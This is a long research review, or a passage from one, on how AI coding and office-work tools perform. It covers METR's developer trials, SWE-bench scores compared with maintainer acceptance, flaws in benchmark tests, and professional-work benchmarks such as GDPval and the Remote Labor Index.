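This test also scores each document by the weighted share of rules it meets, so a document that misses one rule still gets partial credit, though a client might reject it. If a model meets each rule 96% of the time and the rules are independent, it would meet all 20 rules in a document 44% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because the model that judged the documents agreed only moderately well with people, so some of the misses it recorded may be its own mistakes.

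### Requirements that arrive in pieces

Clients rarely state all their requirements at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models perform when they learn requirements one by one. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, and cut each into pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one arithmetic problem, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and mentions only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60 and loses two every 15 minutes.

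In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received instructions in pieces over several messages than when they received complete instructions at the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time of the experiment in spring 2025, wrote correct database queries 97% of the time from complete instructions and 44% of the time from pieces. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording did little harm. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, cutting an instruction into two pieces was enough to lower scores.

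The models mostly kept the ability to do the tasks. Their best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues trace this partly to models answering too early. A model that is told only about the snowball fight assumes the missing numbers and gives a full answer, then builds on that answer even after it is given the real numbers. The same behavior makes a demonstration from a one-line prompt look impressive, because nobody later supplies a fact that contradicts the assumptions.

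Repeating all the requirements in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it got when it had complete instructions at the start. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to gather everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. Models did not do worse when they translated a document a few sentences at a time, since a new sentence didn't change the translation of the earlier ones. A new requirement for a website, however, often changes what is already there.

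The simulated user makes the size of the effect uncertain. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse, because their simulated user always supplied all the facts and real people may not. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points to a bias the other way, because the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption, whereas a client looking at a draft normally would. It attributes the losses mainly to models misreading what users mean, and rewriting the user's messages to make the meaning plain recovered much of the lost performance. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training models further on their own answers to complete instructions closed much of the gap on the same tasks. The models included small ones, such as the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so the weakness looks fixable.

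Xu and colleagues detected no effect of conversation length between four and ten user messages, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. In their benchmark, a strong model had written all the earlier replies, so the model under test never had to recover from its own premature answer. This probably explains why their result differs from Laban and colleagues', and it suggests that a long conversation harms performance less than an early wrong guess.

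## Programming speed on a new program and on existing projects

A program written from scratch has few requirements beyond those in its brief. A change to an existing program also has to fit the rest of the program, including requirements that its maintainers have usually not fully written down. In a randomised experiment in 2022, AI cut the time programmers needed to write a new program by more than half. In a 2025 randomised experiment on existing projects, it made programmers about a fifth slower.

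### A web server from scratch

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested Copilot just before its general release. The tool suggested lines of code or whole functions while the programmer worked. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

The researchers hired 95 professional programmers through the freelance site Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Most were between 25 and 34 and lived in India or Pakistan, and they had about six years' experience on average. They had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that reads a request for a file and returns either the file or the right error code. It did not have to handle real network traffic. Participants got a short brief, a skeleton of the program and twelve automatic tests, which they could read but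 not change. The clock started when they received the files and stopped when all twelve tests first passed. Anyone who finished within half an hour earned $160, and anyone who took more than two and a half hours earned $20.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes that those without it took. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 21% to 89%. All four people who took more than 300 minutes worked without Copilot, but the result held when the researchers excluded them.

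The task was self-contained, and participants could see everything the grading program checked. Peng and colleagues chose a standard task because it gave them a precise measure. They noted that they had not examined code quality or collaborative work on large projects.

### Issues in projects the developers maintained

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on existing projects at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

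Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, issue by issue, whether AI was allowed. Where it was, developers could use any tool they liked or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted each *patch*, a proposed change to the code, to the project's usual review and made the changes the reviewer wanted. They reported the hours they had spent before and after review, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The measure was

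change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Across 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the issues randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% estimate corrects for this.

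The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual issues had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell a long job from a short one, but they were wrong about the effect of the tool.

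That mistake may also help to explain the slowdown. Using AI was optional, so developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. Some also said that AI made the work take less effort, so they might have accepted a few extra minutes. Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the model's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then threw all of it away and did the work by hand. Together, writing prompts and checking and fixing the output took more time than the developers saved on typing.

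### Which differences could explain the gap

The two intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Job length probably doesn't explain it either, since the web server took nearly three hours by hand and METR's issues took two hours on average. Nearly everything else about the two studies differed.

| | Web server, 2022 | METR's trial, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing code | A skeleton | 1.1 million lines on average |
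| Finished when | Twelve visible tests passed | The developer had dealt with the reviewer's comments |
| Developer's knowledge | General experience of JavaScript | Five years on the same project |
| Tool | Suggestions while typing | Mostly an editor with chat and an agent |
| Practice with the tool | A one-minute video | Basic live training; 44% had used Cursor before |
| Pay | More for finishing sooner | By the hour |
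| Timing | Automatic | Reported by the developer |

The developers in METR's trial blamed some of their trouble on the existing code and on their projects' unwritten standards. One said the tool "started editing random other parts of the file", which is hardly possible in a program that has only a skeleton. A developer may also know that an odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it, information the model lacks. The 2022 experiment required no such knowledge.

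Expertise matters because the trials compare developers using AI with similar developers working without it. An expert who can make a change from memory has little time to save by using AI. In METR's trial, the slowdown was larger on issues that developers rated as familiar and on those they could do without looking anything up. But a developer who had never used a feature called Git hooks thought AI had saved three hours on an issue that involved them. Peng and colleagues also found signs that less experienced programmers gained more, though that result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

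The 2025 tools were much more capable than the 2022 one, so if nothing else had changed, the later trial should have shown the larger gain. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports a third set of experiments, which used the older kind of tool on ordinary company work. Three companies, including Microsoft and Accenture, gave a random subset of their developers an assistant that completed code. Across 4,867 developers, the combined result was a 26% increase in completed tasks, with a standard error of 10.3%. In the web-server experiment, finishing in 55.8% less time meant doing about 126% more work per hour. Most of the effect therefore disappeared on real work, even though the tools were similar. The measures are not quite the same, since a developer's week also includes meetings and other work that no code assistant shortens.

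Lack of practice could explain part of the slowdown, but Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others. Hundreds of hours of practice might have helped. The METR developers were paid by the hour, so they had less reason to hurry than the freelancers, but this was true whether or not they were allowed to use AI.

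These two experiments cannot separate the effects of a large codebase, strict reviewers and expert developers, because METR's trial had all three and the web server experiment had none. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found support for five: overoptimism, developers' familiarity with the project, its size and complexity, unreliable output, and context that nobody had written down. They warn against relying on any one of these, because 246 issues are too few to divide reliably into subgroups. To separate the causes, researchers would need newcomers and maintainers to work on the same issues with the same tool, and maintainers to write the web server too.

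Bennett et al. (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, have registered a test of their prediction that AI will help less when the requirements arrive as an interview transcript and the programmer has to work out what the client wants. They will also measure six kinds of expertise beforehand and have the same models attempt every task alone.

### METR's second trial

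METR's first result describes tools from early 2025. That August, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, again with AI allowed or forbidden at random. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, though the returning developers' result was far from their earlier slowdown.

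METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks, and one avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

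Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40. The overall saving is 30%. If the developer keeps those 40 tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI, the trial will show a saving of 10%, even if the researchers assign the remaining tasks at random.

The same thing happened after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks where AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. Others let an agent run while they worked on something else, so they did not know how many hours to report.

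METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound. This seems right, but the missing tasks are the ones on which developers *expected* AI to help most, and in the first trial their expectations were badly wrong. Developers' reluctance to give up the tool shows that they like it, but they may like it because it saves effort rather than time. The true saving is still probably larger than 4% for the new developers and 18% for the returning ones, but nobody can calculate from this data how much larger.

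METR is considering other designs. Assigning developers rather than tasks to each group would stop people from holding back tasks, but even more of them would refuse to take part. Shorter experiments with higher pay might keep people in. Giving everyone a fixed task would also solve most of the problem, but the experiment would again be closer to the toy web server.

### How fast people feel they are

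Without a clean trial, the most common evidence is what developers report about themselves, which the two older experiments show to be unreliable. Peng and colleagues asked both groups how much Copilot had raised, or would have raised, their productivity. Both groups answered 35% on average, although one had just used the tool and the other had only watched a one-minute demonstration. The true gain was larger. METR's developers overestimated their gain by about 40 percentage points, and their estimate barely changed after months of use. In both experiments, developers seem to have reported their general opinion of AI, which underestimated the gain on the toy program and overestimated it on the real projects.

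Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Recalling March 2025, respondents gave a median estimate of 1.3 times for the gain in value. METR's first trial was under way at that time, and its 16 developers were losing time with AI while believing that it saved them 20%, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. The survey respondents were different people and may have had easier projects, but their memory of that spring is a weak check on the trial.

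Seven respondents reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

Even an accurate report of speed can overstate the benefit, because people change what they do when some work becomes faster. METR (2026) imagines an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and patches, where each document or patch takes an hour. If AI doubles the speed of writing patches and the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, the engineer now produces four documents and eight patches.

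- The old day's work, four documents and four patches, would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33.
- The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5.
- If the value of a day is the square root of documents times patches, it has risen from 4 to about 5.66, or 1.41 times.

The three figures differ more when the change in speed is larger. If a patch used to take five hours and now takes one, they become 1.67, 3 and 2.24. An engineer who claims to be three times as fast is then right about today's tasks, but most of those patches were never worth five hours of anyone's time. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it quick.

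Records of actual sessions have the same weakness. METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from seven METR technical staff in January. A model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript, and METR compared that with the time the person spent. The ratio of estimated to actual time ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits, partly because the model's estimates tended to run higher than people's own. In a sample of eight patches by one person, 3.5 would not have existed without AI, and they accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours.

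In the transcripts, the person with the highest ratio kept more than two main agents running at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's first trial timed one issue at a time, so it could have understated the gain for anyone who works this way.

### More patches and fewer finished products

Companies have better records of output than of hours. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers, who gained access to Claude Code and Copilot's command-line agent around the start of 2026. For engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January, they estimated how many patches would have been accepted into the code without the tools, based on the output of colleagues who never used them. The actual number over the next four months was 24% higher, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.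 These engineers could already use Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from older AI tools.

The study did not assign the tools at random, and engineers who were keen to use them may have been more productive that spring for other reasons. When the researchers ran the same analysis as if the tools had arrived in October 2025, they found a change of −1.1%, which is reassuring. The gain did not clearly fade over time. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference within the noise. The gain was larger for Copilot's agent (24.9%) than for Claude Code (11.4%), and the researchers could not explain why. All three work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

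They also acknowledge that counting patches favors engineers who submit small, frequent ones. An engineer who splits one large patch into two doubles the count without doing more work. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each issue before the coin flip.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked developers' output from writing code to releasing software. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on the use of AI tools for more than 100,000 developers, and matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from code completion to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of code changes. They worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the versions meant for users.

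The gains shrink even more between writing code and releasing it for agents that work alongside the developer. These agents raised lines of code by 741%, patches by 65% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the steps people still do, such as reviewing patches and preparing a release. Their data fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work at the next step. In the four app marketplaces they examined, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months did not rise.

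The study was not randomised, measures quality only indirectly, and leaves out software that companies write for internal use. Still, its estimates for agents fit the other evidence from 2026. Measured gains are smaller when the measure covers more of the job.

All of these measurements used tools from before the summer of 2026. Models have improved since then, as the scores on Vibe Code Bench show. The slowdown METR measured in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current models, and an experienced maintainer who uses one today probably saves time, quite possibly more than 18%. The expert's remaining advantage is knowing what the project needs, and the model can pick up more of that when the project's tests and documents spell it out. Somebody still has to decide whether each patch is good enough to accept, and that decision will take up a growing share of the work if models make patches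 almost effortless to produce.

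## Code that passes automated tests and code that maintainers accept

Most software projects have automated tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. Maintainers run these tests on each new patch, then someone reads the patch and may still reject it, perhaps because it duplicates code elsewhere in the project. Programming benchmarks usually stop after the tests, which cost almost nothing to run. METR measured how much difference the missing review makes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that AI companies routinely cited when they released a model.

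### From a bug report to a score

Every task in SWE-bench Verified began as an issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a person has since fixed the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a library for algebra.

1. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) and pastes in the error message.
2. The model receives the text of the report and a copy of the project from before the fix. It cannot see the tests that will grade it.
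3. The model edits the project's files, and the edits make up its patch.
4. A program runs two sets of tests on the patched project. One set fails on the old code and passes with the human fix. Here it checks that `kernS` returns the right expression. The other set passes both before and after the human fix, so a failure there means that the patch has broken something else.
5. The patch passes only if every test in both sets passes.

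OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by cleaning up an older benchmark, SWE-bench, that contained many unfair tasks. It had 93 developers examine 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and dropped a task if any of the three found a serious flaw. This removed more than two thirds of the tasks. Most of the remaining 500 are small. The reviewers thought an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45.

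GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in August 2024, and by February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. The tasks involve real bugs in real code, so they are far closer to real work than writing a page for an invented water bottle. But the maintainer who had to approve the original fix plays no part in the grading, so the score doesn't show that a model can resolve four in five real issues.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

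In March 2026 METR recruited four maintainers to review patches written by language models. Two maintain scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one maintains Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one maintains pytest (which runs tests). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

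The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, in a private copy of each project as it stood when the issue was open. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason, and estimated how much progress the patch had made towards being acceptable.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had in fact accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated the same patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of the refusals must have concerned finishing touches. METR then expressed every model's result as a share of the human one:

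corrected score = share of the model's patches accepted ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a corrected score of 50%. The test scores need no correction, because every human patch passes the tests.

On average, the corrected scores were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or about 33% after the correction. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

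The correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to arbitrarily refuse a good patch by a model as a good patch by a person. That seems reasonable, but the human patches had been part of these projects for years, and a maintainer may have recognised some. If so, 68% is too high, the corrected scores are too low, and the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points.

Other features of the design push the results in both directions. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, which no longer work on such old versions of the code, but METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally require, and removed leftover debugging files from the patches, both of which favoured the models. METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one a maintainer would reject, and used the 31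 failing patches to check that assumption. Those patches covered 27 issues, and a maintainer accepted a failing patch for only one of them.

The models' biggest handicap was that each had a single attempt. Human contributors revise and resubmit a patch when reviewers comment on it, and most of the original human patches went through something like this. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompts could solve many of the remaining problems. But the study does undermine treating a test score as the chance that a maintainer will accept a patch as it stands. METR adds that the gap between test scores and acceptance makes the slowdown in its 2025 trial of experienced developers a little less surprising.

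None of the five models is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Joel Becker, who worked on the study, expects even a tenfold gap to close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

### Why maintainers refused patches that worked

The maintainers classified each rejection by its main reason. The mildest reason was poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's standards. Some patches fixed the issue but broke other code. In the most serious cases, the patch did not fix the issue, even though it had passed every test.

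These reasons differ greatly in how much work they create. A maintainer can ask for shorter code and have it in minutes, whereas a patch that misunderstands the bug may have to be discarded, and somebody has to notice the misunderstanding first. To check whether fussiness alone explained the gap, METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard. By this measure, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

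The mix of reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now due to poor code alone rather than failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly wrote better code. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

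The human fixes in METR's sample averaged 17 lines, which left a model little room to go wrong. An earlier, smaller comparison, reported in METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then checked the patches for faults in core functionality, tests, documentation, formatting and general code quality, and counted a patch as ready only if it had none. METR concluded that the automatic tests overestimated the model.

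Maintainers can have good reasons to reject working code over its quality. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the model had to write one function that prints all of a program's warnings, and use it everywhere. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, so no test of the program's current behaviour could catch the flaw. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there.

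Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write 150 tasks and define what would stop them from accepting a patch. Programs check some of these conditions, and a model judges others using the maintainers' written criteria, so grading is still automatic. When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

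### Whether the gap is growing

METR also estimated that maintainers' acceptance of models' code rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for slower improvement weak, and with only five models it could hardly be stronger.

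The blog Entropic Thoughts drew the much bolder conclusion from METR's figures that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It compared several ways of predicting the later results and found that a flat line did better than a rising one, with an error score of 0.0100 against 0.0129. That conclusion is too strong for data on a handful of models. It also relies on a yes-or-no verdict, which hides the shift METR saw from broken patches to working but untidy ones.

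On the full set of FrontierCode tasks, the best score rose from 51.8% in June to 64.9% by September, for Claude Fable 5. On the 100 hardest tasks, it rose from 34.3% to 53.5%. Cognition revised the benchmark between those dates, which may explain some of the rise.

METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when automated tests judged the code and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. GPT-5's was 39 minutes by the tests and 2 minutes by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because few of the tasks take anyone more than an hour, and METR is confident of little beyond the large difference between them.

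### Tests that reject good patches

Tests can also be stricter than a maintainer. One task in the original SWE-bench came from a scikit-learn user who noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect. The hidden test required the program to warn that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on while discussing the fix. The user's report mentions no warning, and the model could not see the discussion. A model that made the setting work would have failed the test.

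OpenAI's reviewers were supposed to remove such tasks, but some stayed in. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced a detail that a correct solution did not need. One test for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, looked for a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A correct patch with any other name crashed the test.
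- In 18.8%, the tests checked something that the issue never mentioned. One SymPy patch had fixed three separate bugs in a function. The model received the report of only one of them, and the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best model scored 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit, so the remaining failures gave very little information about ability.

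The apparent conflict with METR's finding that tests wrongly rejected patches on only one issue in 27 may come from the samples. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are more common, while METR looked at just 31 patches, which were not randomly chosen. Weak models fail mostly because their patches are wrong. As models improve, faulty tests cause a larger share of their failures, so METR's assumption about failed patches was safer for the models it studied than it would be for current ones.

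Unfair tests don't always lower a model's score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the issue alone. On one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the notes for a later release. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions from memory. Strict tests therefore favor models that have seen the answer over models that have only understood the bug.

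OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed the model in the wrong direction. Other tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers who reviewed the tasks found overly lax tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's automatic reviewers found them in 4.1%.

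The trouble arises because a contributor writes the tests to check one particular change, for colleagues who have already discussed it, and has no reason to allow for a different solution. To address this, Lu and colleagues have a model adapt the tests to each patch, so that a different function name no longer counts as an error.

FrontierCode fails any patch that changes a file outside the task. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, this is why the model scored lower when it was set to think harder. It solved more of the tasks but sometimes added a useful comment in a neighbouring file or edited a page of documentation. Asking the model to be brief and to leave out unnecessary comments reduced these extra changes. Some maintainers would welcome them and others would reject the patch, but one sentence in the brief can tell the model the project's rules.

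### Code that models have not seen

Testing on private code mostly avoids the problem of models remembering answers. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), published in September, presents ten tasks from companies' private code. In one, billing reopens on Monday and every invoice is coming out without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report it and still issue the invoice. Once a customer has paid, the program must file the sale with the tax service under the invoice's number. Invoices between European parties need both sides' VAT registrations.

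The brief contains about ten requirements in one paragraph, and the model must also work out the company's coding conventions from the existing code. Specific Labs says its graders check only what the brief states or what a model could reasonably discover, but admits that the briefs are "slightly underspecified".

Eight models, each running in a coding tool such as Claude Code, tried every task eight times. Fable 5.1 came first, succeeding in 38.8% of its runs, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

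The 640 runs cover only ten tasks, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Fable's lead over Astra is four runs out of 80. More importantly, eight attempts at the same invoice task are little evidence of how a model would do on a new task. If Fable either always or never solved each task, the margin of error on its score would be about 30 points either way. Specific Labs also has an interest in the result, since it licenses private code from companies, and that code is more valuable if the best models are found to fail on it.

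Fable 5.1 has taken several other programming benchmarks, and its scores vary a good deal.

| Benchmark | Where the tasks come from | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Past changes to existing projects | 81.2% |
| DeepSWE | Written from scratch for the benchmark | 67.4% |
| FrontierCode, all 150 tasks | Open-source projects, with their maintainers' standards | 63.6% |
| FrontierCode, the 100 hardest | The same | 50.9% |
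| Real-SWE | Private company code | 38.8% |

All the scores except the last come from Anthropic. They are not strictly comparable, because FrontierCode gives partial credit for quality and the model ran with different tools and settings. Some are also too low. Anthropic reviewed the model's failures on DeepSWE and found that hidden tests had rejected valid patches, including some more careful than the reference solution.

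Fable 5.1's top score of 81.2% probably overstates its ability. If about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%. Fable 5.1 must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

Private code alone probably doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 lost more than half its score, falling from 81.2% to 38.8%. When Scale Labs, which made SWE-bench Pro, compared models on its public tasks and on a set from private code, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8% and GPT-5 from 23.1% to 14.9%, losing about 22% and 35% of their scores. The rest of Fable 5.1's drop presumably comes from the tasks themselves, since a Real-SWE task can involve several connected services and changes to many files.

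GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro, well behind Fable 5.1, and it was also well behind on the private code. A company could therefore have picked the better model from the public scores, but it would have expected either one to solve at least twice as many of its own issues as the private tests suggest.

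## Office exercises and paid freelance projects

Few jobs outside programming come with automatic tests, so a benchmark of office or design work needs another way to judge whether a result is good enough. Three recent benchmarks of this kind are presented as measures of economically valuable work. In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI.

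The RLI consists mostly of projects that real clients paid for, while professionals wrote the tasks in the other two benchmarks specifically for testing. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) contrasts GDPval, where models beat experts more than half the time in some occupations, with the RLI, where agents at first completed less than 3% of projects. Most of this gap seems to come from the many other differences between the benchmarks, so it isn't strong evidence that models do well on exercises but fail at real jobs.

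### How the three benchmarks work

For GDPval, OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks. In one, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to send a quote to a possible client. The brief includes a price list, but the model must look up the World Health Organization standards the quote has to meet. Experts in the same occupation then compare the model's file with a professional's, without labels, and pick the better one or call a tie. Each comparison takes them over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders could sometimes have recognized a model's file anyway, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

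GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% combines 60% wins with 14% ties. The other 26% were losses, so graders preferred the model's work more than twice as often as the professional's.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) presents 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The model works in one of 33 simulated workplaces, where the files it needs are mixed with duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients. One task is to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under EU law. The folder holds the details of the breach and articles on the law, but also files on another client and on privacy laws outside the EU. About 90% of the tasks call for a written answer. A grading model checks the answer against a list of criteria. The answer must meet all of them to pass, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026),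 a study that ran the benchmark with different sets of tools.

For *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, paid freelancers $41 on average for copies of work they had already done. Most of the freelancers came from Upwork, the site where Peng and colleagues found their programmers. From 550 projects the researchers kept 240, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and games. Three people compare each AI result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's result at least as good as the freelancer's.

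| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals, based on their own work | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | Mostly finished Upwork projects |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Far more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Usual result | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | A written answer | 3D models, video, images, audio |
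| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation | A model with a list of criteria | Three trained graders |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

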